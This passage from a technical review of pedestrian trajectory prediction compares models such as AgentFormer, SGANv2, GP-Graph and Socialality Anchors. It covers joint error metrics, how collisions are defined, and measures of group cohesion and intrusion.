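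MemoNet has the lowest ADE of the seven methods. Its error nearly doubles, from 0.219 m to 0.428 m, under JADE, which requires all the pedestrians' paths to come from one sample. AgentFormer and View Vertically then have lower errors than MemoNet, and Y-Net drops from third to sixth. The increase varies widely between methods. JADE is 12% higher than ADE for Social GAN and 95% higher for MemoNet, although Weng and colleagues describe the joint errors as about twice as large across the board.

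The increase is much larger in scenes with more people. The ETH set averages 1.4 people per test case, and MemoNet's error there rises from 0.410 m to 0.499 m. In Univ, which averages 25.7 people, it rises from 0.244 m to 0.686 m. Some of the increase must come from scoring unrelated people together, as with the ten strangers, so the table doesn't show how much comes from failing to predict interactions.

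Social GAN has by far the highest ADE, yet it has fewer collisions than five of the six more accurate predictors. Finet and colleagues confirm that it uses the same random draw for everyone in a scene, which may be one reason it has fewer collisions. The small gap between its ADE and JADE fits this explanation, but the gap would also be small if its 20 samples were nearly alike. Picking the best sample for each person would then give almost the same error as picking the best one for the whole scene.

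### Training with a joint loss

To AgentFormer's existing term, which improves the closest path for each person separately, Weng and colleagues added one that improves the closest sample for the whole scene:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i} \min_{k} \left\lVert \hat{Y}_i^{(k)} - Y_i \right\rVert^2}_{\text{separate term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\min_{k} \sum_{i} \left\lVert \hat{Y}_i^{(k)} - Y_i \right\rVert^2}_{\text{joint term}}$$

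For the two friends at the corner, the separate term is zero when one sample has A turning left and another has B turning left, but the joint term stays large until a single sample has both turning left.

With the joint term, AgentFormer's JADE fell by 7% and its JFDE by 10%. Its collision rate fell by 14%, from 6.3% to 5.4%, although the training did not penalise collisions. Its ADE rose by 5%, so the change would have looked like a step backwards on the standard scores alone.

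Weng and colleagues conclude that optimising for joint error naturally reduces collisions, but this holds for only one of their two models. Joint View Vertically's JADE is 4% lower than the original model's, but its collision rate is higher, at 8.8% compared with 7.7%. Most of the increase comes from Univ, where the rate rose from 21.2% to 27.6%.

Weng and colleagues also tried leaving out the separate term. AgentFormer trains in two steps, learning first to produce paths and then to make its samples differ. With only the joint term in both steps, the collision rate fell further, to 5.1%, but JADE was no better than the original model's (0.386 m against 0.384 m), and ADE rose to 0.293 m. They suggest that predicting everyone correctly at once is too hard to learn without also learning to predict each person correctly.

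For AgentFormer they broke the collision rate down by situation. One person can be in several of these categories:

| Situation | Share of people | AgentFormer | Joint AgentFormer | Recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a group | 44% | 10.3% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Near someone going a different way | 61% | 20.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Following or leading someone | 3% | 12.4% | 10.3% | 2.8% |

Predicted group members therefore collided about ten times as often as real ones. The joint term reduced this by 18%, less than the 23% in the paper's text, and still left the rate at about eight times the real one. These figures can't be compared with the overall rate of 6.3%, because if 61% of people collide 20.1% of the time, they alone bring the rate for everyone to over 12%. The overall rate probably weights the five sets equally, while the breakdown weights each person equally, and most of the people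 are in Univ.

The breakdown is less informative about groups than it seems. Weng and colleagues count people who move in parallel as a group, even if they are strangers. The collisions can be with people inside or outside the group. A model could even lower the collision rate by predicting that friends drift apart, since people farther apart collide less often.

Some of their pictures show the kinds of predictions that scoring each person separately encourages. AgentFormer often predicts that a person who is standing still will suddenly walk off, although only 5.5% of the people in the recordings do this. A few such guesses don't worsen the score when only each person's best path counts. MemoNet sometimes predicts that the members of a standing group will walk off in different directions. The joint version of AgentFormer does better in these examples, but Weng and colleagues chose them to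 illustrate the difference.

### What counts as a collision

The collision rate is the share of predicted people who come too close to someone else, averaged over all samples:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, \min_{j \neq i,\; t} \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^{t,k} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}_j^{t,k} \right\rVert < c \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The threshold $c$ is a distance between the centres of two bodies, and researchers disagree about its value. Weng and colleagues use 0.2 m, less than half the width of a body, so two predicted people can overlap by more than half without counting as a collision. *PEDRA* (Appelle and Lynch, 2025), a set of tests for pedestrians in computer-generated video, uses 0.1 m. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory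 Prediction* (Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried, 2025) treats each person as a circle with a radius of 0.2 m, which gives a threshold of 0.4 m.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a forecast counts as a collision. In the earlier example of a man passing two friends, one forecast put him 0.3 m from the nearer friend, which is a collision at a threshold of 0.4 m but not at 0.2 m. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 to check a vehicle's planned path against the actual paths of others. Between pedestrians, a threshold of 0.6 m would count many real pairs as colliding, since pairs on the crowded shopping street that Moussaïd's team filmed walked 0.54 m apart.

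Even 0.4 m is too much for a dense crowd. Alia and colleagues used recordings from a festival in Lyon, with up to 2.2 people per square metre, and found many real people closer together than that. They call these false collisions. This makes it hard to interpret some of their results for Social LSTM:

| Density | ADE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 m | 41% |
| Medium | 0.35 m | 29% |
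| High | 0.24 m | 34% |
| Very high | 0.26 m | 51% |

ADE in the densest scenes is about half that in the least dense, but more of the predicted people collide. ADE is probably lower because people in a packed crowd can't go far in four seconds. Some of the 51% would also count as colliding in the recording, and penalizing a model for those collisions can teach it the wrong spacing. When Alia and colleagues tested an existing penalty that used the fixed radius of 0.2 m, the collision rate in the densest scenes fell to 39%, but ADE rose to 0.32 m.

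*VISTA* (Da Silva Martins, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle, 2025) avoids false collisions by setting the collision threshold to the largest distance at which the recorded people never collide. This adapts to the crowd, but the two people who came closest determine the threshold for everyone, so a single hug or tracking error could make it tiny.

Researchers also count collisions in different ways. Alia and colleagues give an example with three people and 12 predicted steps, in which two of the people overlap at one step. The same forecast can have three very different rates:

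| What the rate is a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Positions (each person at each step) | 2 of 36 | 5.6% |
| Pairs of people at each step | 1 of 36 | 2.8% |

Weng's and Alia's teams report collisions as a share of people, Appelle and Lynch as a share of positions, and Da Silva Martins and colleagues as a share of pairs at each step, so VISTA's rate of 0.03% can't be compared directly with Joint AgentFormer's 5.4%. Comparisons within one paper are more informative. On festival recordings from Lyon, VISTA and an earlier model called MART had almost the same best-of-20 ADE (0.18 m and 0.17 m), but their collision rates were 0.03% and 2.14%.

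For Y-Net on drone recordings of the Stanford campus, Weng and colleagues report a collision rate of 0.00, while Da Silva Martins and colleagues report 8.11%. Both teams retrained the model, so they did not test exactly the same version, but their definitions of a collision probably explain more of the difference. Positions in these recordings are in pixels, so a threshold of 0.2 m has no direct meaning.

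Checking for collisions only at the predicted steps can miss head-on ones. Two people who walk towards each other, each at 1.2 m/s, get 0.96 m closer every 0.4 s. If they meet halfway between two steps, they are 0.48 m apart at both, so a check for distances under 0.4 m misses the collision. Weng and colleagues avoid this by checking the line segments between positions. This problem matters less in a slow festival crowd.

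### Why zero collisions is the wrong target

Real people sometimes touch, and even at 0.2 m, Weng and colleagues found a collision rate of 2.1% on the recorded paths in Univ. SRA leaves out the collision rate because contact is normal in team sports and it would penalise correct forecasts. Appelle and Lynch compare collisions per frame with those in the real video, so a model with too few also scores badly. They run the same tracking program on both videos so that tracking errors affect both.

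A forecast with no collisions can also be wrong in other ways. It might predict that everyone stops, which Appelle and Lynch would detect with a separate measure, the share of people who move less than 0.2 m in total. They compare this share with reality too. A forecast might also send two friends off in different directions, or have a man walk between two people who are 0.9 m apart. If he walks halfway between them, he passes each at 0.45 m, which is not a collision at any of the thresholds for pedestrians above.

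Measures of personal space are stricter, but they don't solve this problem. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) reviews several that researchers use for robots, such as how long two people's personal zones overlap and how soon they would collide if neither changed course. It concludes from simulations that these measures don't directly capture whether a robot is cooperative. They have a more basic fault for groups, because friends are inside each other's personal space all the time.

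### Measuring cohesion, intrusion and passing distance

To measure how a forecast treats groups, researchers first have to label the groups from the full recording. The labels must not come from the forecast, because a pair that the model splits up would then not be labelled as a group and would be left out of the test.

Researchers have published measures of group cohesion, but for other purposes. *Towards an Integrated Approach to Crowd Analysis and Crowd Synthesis* (2013) measures how spread out a simulated group is by drawing the smallest polygon around its members and comparing the polygon's area with the size of the group. If people are treated as points, this fails for pairs, because the polygon is a line with no area however far apart they are. *CoMet* (2021) gives a robot a cohesion score for each group it sees, which adds up terms for how close together the members are, how fast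 they walk, how many there are and how they interact. The score helps the robot decide which groups to treat as close-knit. It was not designed to test whether a predicted group stays together, and it rises with the number of members.

A simpler measure is the split rate, the share of predicted groups that come apart. It is a new proposal based on the distances in real pairs:

$$S = \frac{1}{GK}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\, \min_{t = T-2,\dots,T} d_g^{\,t,k} > L \,\right]$$

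There are $G$ groups, and $d_g^{\,t,k}$ is the distance between the two members of pair $g$ at step $t$ in sample $k$. A pair counts as split if its members are more than $L$ apart at each of the last three steps, so a pair can separate briefly to let someone through and close again without counting as split. Setting $L$ to 2 m leaves room for pairs walking in single file, who usually keep 0.95 to 1.3 m apart. For a larger group, $d$ can be the largest distance from any member to their nearest fellow member. A group of four that divides into two pairs then doesn't count as split, which seems right, since Gregorj and colleagues note that large groups tend to break up into twos and threes.

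Gregorj and colleagues' definition of intrusion counts anyone who comes closer to a pair's midpoint than the distance between the two people, so it also includes people who pass outside the pair. Halving that limit doesn't fully solve the problem. If two people walked in single file 1.2 m apart, the halved limit would be 0.6 m, and anyone who passed 0.5 m to their side would still count as intruding.

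A stricter test, also a proposal, is whether the outsider crosses the line between the two members. Call the members' positions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ and the outsider's position $\mathbf{c}$. At the moment when $\mathbf{c}$ is on the straight line through $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, calculate

$$u = \frac{(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{a})\cdot(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})}{\lVert \mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a} \rVert^2}$$

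This is 0 at one member, 1 at the other and 0.5 midway between them, so a value between 0 and 1 indicates an intrusion. If the members are at (0, −0.45) and (0, 0.45) and the man crosses at (0, 0), then $u$ = 0.5 and he walks between them. If he crosses at (0, 1.2), then $u$ = 1.83 and he goes around them. The crossing usually happens between two predicted steps, so its position has to be estimated from the steps before and after.

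Passing distance also has a published definition, the closest distance $r_0$ between the outsider and the pair's midpoint. The table applies the measures to four invented samples of the man meeting the two friends, who start 0.9 m apart:

| What happens in the sample | Collision (0.4 m) | Split | Intrusion | Passing distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He goes around them | no | no | no | 1.2 m |
| He walks between them | no | no | yes | 0 m |
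| He goes around them, and they end up 3 m apart | no | yes | no | 1.2 m |
| All three stop before they meet | no | no | no | they never pass |

The collision rate is zero, and the split and intrusion rates are both 25%. Whether 25% is too high depends on how often real pedestrians do these things. If a quarter of real walkers go through this kind of pair but real pairs almost never separate, the intrusion rate is right and the split rate is much too high.

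The comparison therefore needs real encounters of the same kind. It is best to select them from the 3.2 s of observed movement, for example by choosing people whose straight-line course would take them within 1.5 gaps of a pair's midpoint, the range in which Gregorj and colleagues found that the type of pair mattered. Choosing only people who later came close to a pair would leave out those who avoided it early.

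It also needs many encounters. If 25 of 100 real walkers went through, the standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 100}$, or about 4 percentage points, so models with intrusion rates of 20% and 30% would fit the data about equally well. A few dozen encounters can be enough to detect a model that never predicts an intrusion, but they are too few to rank two reasonable models.

Comparing average passing distances is not enough. Suppose two of four real walkers pass 0.2 m from the midpoint and two pass at 1.2 m, while a model puts all four at 0.7 m. Both averages are 0.7 m, but the model's walkers all bump into one of the friends. Appelle and Lynch compare distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, we would have to move the values of one to turn it into the other. With equal numbers of values, we can sort both lists and average the differences.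 The distance is 0.5 m here, and it would be zero for a model that predicted two passes at 0.2 m and two at 1.2 m.

### Asking people to judge the paths

Another way to test whether a path is acceptable is to show it to people. *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2023) had 302 people compare pairs of pedestrian paths and choose the one that looked more real. They preferred the real path to a simple computer-generated one 89% of the time. When the alternative was a real person's path in virtual reality, 36.5% chose the virtual-reality path. A figure of 50% would mean that people couldn't tell the difference.

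*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) used human ratings of realism instead. Participants watched 12 videos of a vehicle meeting a pedestrian and rated the realism of each from 1 to 5. The analysis left out 7 of the 51 participants because their answers seemed inattentive or biased. Footage of the simulator's built-in autopilot scored lower than the other videos, and participants disagreed more about it.

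These tests can identify crude errors, but people have mistaken ideas about real crowds. In *A Turing Test for Crowds* (2019), many participants attributed sudden changes of movement to the simulated crowd, when in fact the real people made them. Another common assumption, which came up with 22 participants, was that real people avoid close contact and simulated ones collide. Judges like these would mark down an accurate forecast of people brushing past each other.

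Professionals are more tolerant of collisions. For *A Perceptually-Validated Metric for Crowd Trajectory Quality Evaluation*, Cabrero Daniel, Marques and colleagues (2021) interviewed six people from animation and crowd-simulation companies and sent a questionnaire to nine other experts. One said that a collision is better than an abrupt change of direction, and another that some tolerance is needed because collisions happen in real life. The researchers combined features such as walking speed, turning and collisions into one quality score, but deliberately left out groups. They based the score's values on the experts' answers and real data. In an online experiment, the score agreed well with ordinary viewers' judgements.

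Two studies tested how people perceive simulated groups. *Assessing the perceived realism of agent grouping dynamics for adaptation and simulation* (2019) had 78 people judge simulated crowds with different amounts of grouping. Most of the versions that looked most real matched what the researchers had measured in three pedestrian areas, but viewers accepted too many groups more readily than too few. *Data-Driven Modeling of Group Entitativity in Virtual Environments* (2018) showed people videos of three simulated walkers, who seemed more like a unit when they walked at the same speed on similar paths. This finding supports using distance and speed to measure cohesion, but neither study examined how an outsider should get past a group.

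*Trajeform* (2026) points out that ratings also depend on how the bodies are animated, what they wear and the viewers' own experience. A fair test of a predictor would show recorded and predicted paths in the same plain style and include real intrusions. Viewers would rate realism and politeness separately, because a correct forecast can show someone being rude.

### A scoring procedure

These scores can be combined into one test:

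1. Label the groups from the full recordings, and select the encounters from the observed 3.2 s. Use the same labels and encounters for every model.
2. Report JADE and JFDE next to ADE and FDE, for 20 samples and for a smaller number such as 5. Calculate JADE again after shuffling the samples.
3. Report the share of people who collide, over all samples, at both 0.2 m and 0.4 m. Check between time steps, and give the same figures for the recorded paths.
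4. Calculate the split rate, intrusion rate and passing distances over all samples. Compare them with the recorded encounters, separately for each kind of group if the labels allow it.
5. Put the constant-velocity rule through the same test. Two friends who walk in parallel stay together under this rule, so a low split rate alone proves little.
6. Train each model several times, and give the number of encounters and the uncertainty of every rate.
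7. If people also rate the paths, mix in recorded ones and report how often the raters mistake those for predictions.

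## Changing the model to keep groups together and people apart

Researchers have mainly tried to correct these failures by giving the discriminator information about everyone in the scene, building groups into the model, or penalising forecasts in which bodies overlap. Several experiments with these methods have reduced collisions, but there is much less evidence about how the predicted groups behave.

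### A discriminator that receives everyone's path

Social GAN's discriminator scores one person's path at a time, so a smooth path straight through another pedestrian can get a high score. Kothari and Alahi, in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, argue that such a discriminator can't teach the generator to avoid other people, because the generator can learn only from mistakes the discriminator detects. Their model, SGANv2, gives both networks information about other people at every time step.

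At every observed and predicted step, SGANv2 turns a person's velocity into a list of numbers, joins it to a second list that summarises the neighbours, and feeds the result to the generator's LSTM. The second list comes from a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each 0.6 m wide, covering an area about 7 m across. During the forecast, the neighbours' positions are the model's own predictions, so the predicted people can react to each other. They can't do this in Social GAN if it pools information about neighbours only once.

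The discriminator receives the same kind of list for every step of the path, observed and predicted. It processes these lists with a transformer, a network that compares every item in a sequence with every other item. If two people walk through each other halfway through the forecast, the collision appears in the lists for those steps.

During training, the generator forecasts one person while the neighbours follow their recorded future paths. In use, it forecasts everyone at once, so it has to avoid neighbours whose predicted paths may be wrong. The equations also give each person a separate random draw, so two friends don't share one as they do in Social GAN.

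Social-BiGAT (Kosaraju and colleagues, 2019) is between the two designs. According to Kothari and Alahi, it has one discriminator for single paths and another for the whole scene, and the scene discriminator accounts for interactions only once, at the end of the prediction. A forecast in which two people walk through each other midway and end up 3 m apart could still get a high score from the scene discriminator.

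To compare the three designs, Kothari and Alahi used TrajNet++, a benchmark of simulated and real scenes chosen because people in them interact. Each scene has one main person, and the collision rate counts only that person's collisions. Kothari and Alahi first trained the models on simulated scenes without the variety loss, so that the generator had to learn avoidance from the discriminator. The collision rate was 24.9% for Social GAN, 8.4% for Social-BiGAT and 0.2% for SGANv2. The simulated people never collide, so the right target rate for these scenes is zero.

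A version of SGANv2 with an LSTM discriminator also had few collisions (0.8%), but its walkers finished slightly farther from their goals, 8.8 m away on average compared with 8.6 m in the simulation. Kothari and Alahi say that these walkers tended to stop. With the transformer discriminator, the average distance was 8.6 m.

This experiment supports the argument about discriminators, but the differences are much smaller when the models also train with the variety loss, as Social GAN normally does. The variety loss pulls the closest sample towards the actual path, and actual paths mostly avoid other people, so a model learns some avoidance from this loss alone. The table shows collision rates for models trained with the variety loss. The last column is the average over the five ETH and UCY sets.

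| Model | Simulated TrajNet++ | Real TrajNet++ | ETH and UCY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety loss only, no discriminator | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Social GAN | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Social-BiGAT | – | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| SGANv2, uncorrected | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| SGANv2, corrected at run time | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

On the real TrajNet++ scenes, all five have an ADE of 0.5 m and an FDE of 1.0 m for the best of three samples, rounded to the nearest 0.1 m. Social GAN had the same collision rate there as a model trained with only the variety loss, so its discriminator made no difference to collisions. SGANv2's design lowered the rate from 3.5% to 3.1%, and correcting the forecasts afterwards lowered it to 2.3%. On ETH and UCY, nearly all of SGANv2's improvement over Social GAN came from the correction.

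Information about neighbours matters much more in the generator than in the discriminator. In a separate comparison on the real TrajNet++ scenes, the collision rate was 9.6% when neither network received this information, 3.9% when only the generator did, and 3.1% when both did.

### Correcting forecasts at run time

Most adversarial models use only the generator once training is over. SGANv2 also keeps its discriminator. If the main person collides with someone in a forecast, the program moves the predicted path a little in the direction that raises the discriminator's score, and repeats this up to five times:

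$$\hat{Y}^{(m+1)} = \hat{Y}^{(m)} - \eta\, \nabla\, \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D(\hat{Y}^{(m)}) - 1\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{Y}^{(m)}$ is the path after $m$ corrections and $D$ is its score, which training pushes towards 1 for real paths and 0 for generated ones. The symbol $\nabla$ means the slope of the expression after it with respect to each predicted position, and $\eta$ is 0.01. The corrections don't change the generator's weights.

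The path moves further when the score changes more steeply with position. If a path has a score of 0.2 and moving one of its positions to the left raises the score by 2 per metre, the first correction moves that position by 0.01 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.016 m, and five corrections move it by about 7 cm. That is enough to turn a slight overlap into a near miss, but separating two people who meet head-on would take a steeper slope or more corrections.

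The correction removed about 70% of the remaining collisions on the simulated scenes and about 30% on the real ones. It raised the average forecast time per scene from 22 ms to 77 ms, which Kothari and Alahi consider fast enough for real-time use.

These collision rates are a favourable test of the correction, because the program looks for collisions, changes only the paths that have them, and is then scored on how many remain. The unchanged ADE and FDE show that it doesn't reduce collisions by moving the predicted paths far from where people really went.

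The correction can't detect most errors involving groups, because no collision occurs when a man walks between two friends without touching them or when the friends drift apart. The discriminator could in principle learn during training that such paths are rare, but Kothari and Alahi measured only collisions and distances and did not test groups separately.

One test of whether the samples cover different outcomes used a scene from Forking Paths, a dataset in which the same beginning has several possible futures. The scene has four main outcomes. In pictures of the results, a model trained with the variety loss spread its samples almost evenly over the area, while one trained with Social GAN's adversarial objective produced only one outcome. SGANv2, trained with a different adversarial objective and corrected at run time, produced all four. Covering the different outcomes matters for predicting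 intrusions at about the right rate, but pictures of one scene don't show how accurate the proportions are.

### Detecting groups from the predictor's hidden states

Another approach is to determine who is walking with whom. In *GD-GAN*, Fernando, Denman and colleagues (2018) trained an adversarial predictor, then used what it had learned to find groups without group labels.

Their model summarises each person's past together with that of up to 30 neighbours, with up to ten each to the left, in front and to the right. It weights each neighbour by one divided by the distance, so someone 1 m away counts four times as much as someone 4 m away. The generator forecasts a path from this summary. An extra penalty during training keeps most of the numbers in the hidden states close to zero, which makes different people's hidden states easier to tell apart.

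After the forecast, the program compresses each person's hidden states and links people whose compressed values are close together. People connected through a chain of links belong to the same group. Friends tend to have close values because they have similar paths and neighbours.

Fernando and colleagues' model detected 83% of the pairs in the ETH scene and 93% in Hotel. For a busier scene filmed outside a university, they report 63% in one table and 68% in another. Adversarial training helped, as a version trained without the discriminator detected 53% in the busier scene.

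But the grouping comes after the forecast and doesn't affect it. The program might correctly label two people as a pair and still predict that they will separate. Fernando and colleagues tested the forecasts with ADE and FDE, and their model had lower errors than Social GAN (an ADE of 0.63 m compared with 0.92 m on ETH, for 15 predicted steps). They scored the grouping separately, against human labels. Neither test measures how the members of a group move relative to each other in the forecast.

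### Merging a group into one node

Bae, Park and Jeon (2022), in *Learning Pedestrian Group Representations for Multi-modal Trajectory Prediction*, use the groups to make the forecast. Their method, GP-Graph, is an addition to existing predictors, especially those that represent people as the nodes of a graph. It works in four steps:

1. A small network turns each person's past into a list of numbers. Two people count as companions if the distance $D_{ij}$ between their lists is below a threshold $\pi$, which the model learns. Companions of companions join the same group.
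2. The method averages the members' features, so that each group becomes one node.
3. The predictor processes three graphs: one of all individuals, one with links only between members of the same group, and one of whole groups. It uses the same weights for all three.
4. The method copies each group's result back to its members, and another small network combines the three results into a forecast for each person.

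A yes-or-no threshold is difficult to train, because a slight change in $\pi$ usually changes nothing and so gives no indication of which way to adjust it. When calculating these adjustments, Bae and colleagues replace the threshold with a smooth curve, before scaling the values for each person to add up to 1:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left((D_{ij} - \pi)/0.1\right)}$$

With $\pi = 1$, a pair at a distance of 0.9 gets a value of 0.73, and a pair at 1.1 gets 0.27. Training can then raise or lower these values gradually.

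This design helps with a weakness of max pooling, which treats a couple as two separate neighbours when predicting the path of a man walking towards them. GP-Graph also treats the couple as a single group. The group's average doesn't include its size or width, so a couple could look much like one person walking midway between them, but the graph of individuals still provides those details.

The method also changes how people share random numbers. Social GAN uses one random draw for the whole scene, which can make unrelated people all slow down or turn the same way. Using a separate draw for each person can split up friends. GP-Graph gives each group its own draw, so two friends can turn left together while a stranger behind them turns right.

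This change made no difference to ADE or FDE on any of the five sets, and Bae and colleagues attribute this to best-of-20 scoring. Their evidence that the change keeps groups together is a picture showing three samples for each way of sharing the random numbers. They could have tested this properly by measuring JADE or counting separated pairs.

The rest of the method did affect the scores. These are averages over the ETH and UCY sets, with the original predictor first and the version with GP-Graph second:

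| Predictor | ADE | FDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.29 m | 0.76 → 0.49 m | 5.0 → 3.3% |
| SGCN | 0.37 → 0.23 m | 0.65 → 0.39 m | 2.8 → 1.9% |
| STAR | 0.26 → 0.26 m | 0.53 → 0.44 m | 1.6 → 1.3% |
| PECNet | 0.33 → 0.29 m | 0.60 → 0.44 m | 4.1 → 2.8% |

The graph of whole groups contributes most. Used alone with SGCN, it gave an ADE of 0.25 m, compared with 0.32 m for the graph of links within groups.

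It is less clear that the improvement comes from identifying the right groups. GP-Graph found only about 80% of the labelled pairs in the ETH and Hotel scenes. When Bae and colleagues gave it the correct groups, the FDE fell by 1 cm on ETH and 2 cm on Hotel, and the collision rates fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. Either the missing pairs hardly matter, or these scores are barely sensitive to their effect.

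Bae and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails to keep a large group together when someone joins it or when its members go around both sides of an obstacle to avoid a collision. They don't consider this a big problem, because treating people separately makes sense when they are about to move differently. But these are the moments when a planner most needs a prediction of whether the group will come back together.

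### Letting each person's group vary

*Socialality Anchors* adds a grouping rule that differs from person to person. Its predecessor, a 2025 conference paper, used the same distance limit for everyone. The new model calculates two numbers for each person $i$, both between −1 and 1: $\tau_i^a$ for distance and $\tau_i^b$ for speed. A neighbour $j$ belongs to the person's group if both of these conditions hold:

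$$\max_t \frac{d_{ij}^t}{p_i} < 1 + \tau_i^a, \qquad \left|\frac{p_j}{p_i} - 1\right| < \left|\tau_i^b\right|$$

$d_{ij}^t$ is the distance between the two people at step $t$, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the total distances they each move. Consider a woman who moves 5 m, with values of −0.7 and 0.2. Her group is everyone who stays within 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 m of her and moves between 4 and 6 m. This includes a friend who stays 0.8 m from her and moves 4.9 m, but not a man who overtakes her and moves 8 m.

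The rule covers the observed steps and a short preliminary forecast, so someone who is about to walk away can drop out of the group. The woman's group can also include her friend even when the friend's group doesn't include her.

The model processes companions and other people separately. It sorts the others into those ahead on the left, those ahead on the right and those behind. For the people behind, it uses only their distance, not their speed or direction. This builds in the limited field of view that Social GAN would have had to learn.

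The distance rule has a weakness when people stand still, because the limit is at most twice the distance the person moves. If two friends chat 0.8 m apart and each shifts by only 0.3 m, the limit is at most 0.6 m, so the model can't treat them as a group. *Socialality Anchors* presents tighter limits for slow walkers as realistic, but people standing together are a common kind of group, and earlier predictors sometimes predicted that they would walk off in different directions.

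The tests cover only best-of-20 ADE and FDE, and pictures. The average ADE is 0.17 m and the average FDE is 0.29 m, compared with 0.18 m and 0.29 m for the predecessor. The paper reports an ADE about 41% lower than GP-Graph's, but that comparison is with GP-Graph combined with Social-STGCNN or PECNet. The SGCN version of GP-Graph had an ADE of 0.23 m, which makes the reduction about 26%.

In one experiment, these scores depended little on getting the groups right. The researchers replaced the learned groups with random ones, assigning 20% to 80% of the people in a scene to a person's group. ADE rose by only 2 to 15 mm, depending on the scene and the percentage. Putting everyone in one group raised it by 21 to 93 mm. The researchers conclude that the model benefits from structured groups, not arbitrary ones. The scores were better with the learned groups, but an increase of a few millimetres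 is too small to show that those groups are correct.

The experiment also suggests that knowing who is in the group contributes almost nothing to the paper's largest improvement. On the ETH set, ADE falls from 0.510 m in a version without any grouping to 0.233 m in the full model, but it is still only 0.237 m when the full design treats nobody as a companion. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from the way the model processes neighbours.

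Training does not coordinate the forecasts of two friends. The loss is computed from the sampled path closest to the true one for each person separately, as in the standard score, so the model can learn that two people are companions without learning to make them turn the same way in the same sample.

### Penalising overlap

The most direct way to keep people apart is to make overlapping bodies costly during training. Alia and colleagues did this with Social LSTM in November 2025. Their loss adds a collision penalty to the average displacement error:

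$$\mathcal{L} = \text{ADE} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{\substack{j \neq i \\ d_{ij}^t < 2R}} \left(1 - \frac{d_{ij}^t}{2R}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}^t$ is the predicted distance between two people, $R$ is the radius of the circle that stands for a body, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty for a pair is zero if the circles don't overlap and rises to 1 if the two centres coincide.

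The radius adapts to the crowd. At each future step, the method finds all recorded pairs less than 0.4 m apart and takes half their average distance. It then averages these values over the 12 steps. In an example from the paper, this gives a radius of 0.163 m, so the penalty applies to people less than 0.326 m apart. A prediction that puts two people 0.2 m apart gets a penalty of 0.39, and one that puts them 0.35 m apart gets none. With a fixed radius of 0.2 m, the penalties would be 0.5 and 0.13.

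The adaptive radius reduces false collisions but doesn't eliminate them. Because the radius is the average distance between the closest recorded pairs, some real pairs are always closer than that, and the loss would penalise even a perfect forecast of them.

Alia and colleagues compared their penalty with one that Korbmacher and Tordeux published in 2024, which depends on how soon people would collide and uses a fixed radius. These are the results for festival recordings from Lyon that mix sparse and dense crowds:

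| Model | ADE | FDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM, no penalty | 0.257 m | 0.473 m | 39.3% |
| With time-to-collision penalty | 0.288 m | 0.532 m | 26.1% |
| With adaptive overlap penalty | 0.248 m | 0.445 m | 29.9% |
| Social GAN | 0.28 m | 0.51 m | 39.5% |

The time-to-collision penalty removed a third of the collisions but raised ADE by 12%. The adaptive penalty removed about a quarter and lowered ADE slightly, but Alia and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to reduce collisions as far as possible without raising ADE or FDE. They note that a higher $\lambda$ usually prevents more collisions but makes the predicted positions less accurate.

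The benefit was largest in sparse crowds and smallest in dense ones. When the model was trained and tested on each density separately, the collision rate fell from 41% to 23% in the sparsest recordings and from 51% to 47% in the densest. The sparsest test set has only 96 paths, so the number of colliding paths there fell from 39 to 22.

A penalty adds no time to the forecast, unlike SGANv2's correction, and it works with any model trained by gradient descent. Alia and colleagues didn't test groups, and their penalty applies equally to friends and strangers. It doesn't discourage forecasts of a man walking through a 0.9 m gap, and it doesn't bring two friends back together after they separate. If two friends overlap in a forecast, moving them either 0.5 m or 5 m apart lowers the penalty, and only the displacement error favours the smaller distance.

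### Where adversarial models stand

Adversarial predictors are no longer the most accurate. The main alternatives differ in how they produce several futures. A variational model learns to compress possible futures into a short code, then draws codes at random to make forecasts. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a path remains. Transformers are a way of processing input rather than generating futures, so they aren't a direct alternative. Finet and colleagues treat the two as parts that one model can combine, and the adversarial model SGANv2 has a transformer in its discriminator.

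The table compares best-of-20 errors on ETH and UCY. *Socialality Anchors* supplies the figures for GroupNet, a variational model that represents groups, and UPDD, a diffusion model. SGANv2's figures are averages of published values rounded to 0.1 m.

| Model | Year | Type | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN with pooling | 2018 | Adversarial | 0.61 m | 1.21 m |
| SGANv2 | 2022 | Adversarial | 0.42 m | 0.72 m |
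| GroupNet | 2022 | Variational | 0.25 m | 0.44 m |
| UPDD | 2024 | Diffusion | 0.17 m | 0.32 m |
| Socialality | 2026 | Transformer | 0.17 m | 0.29 m |

Accuracy on these recordings has changed little since 2021, when Y-Net, which can also use a map, reached 0.18 m and 0.27 m.

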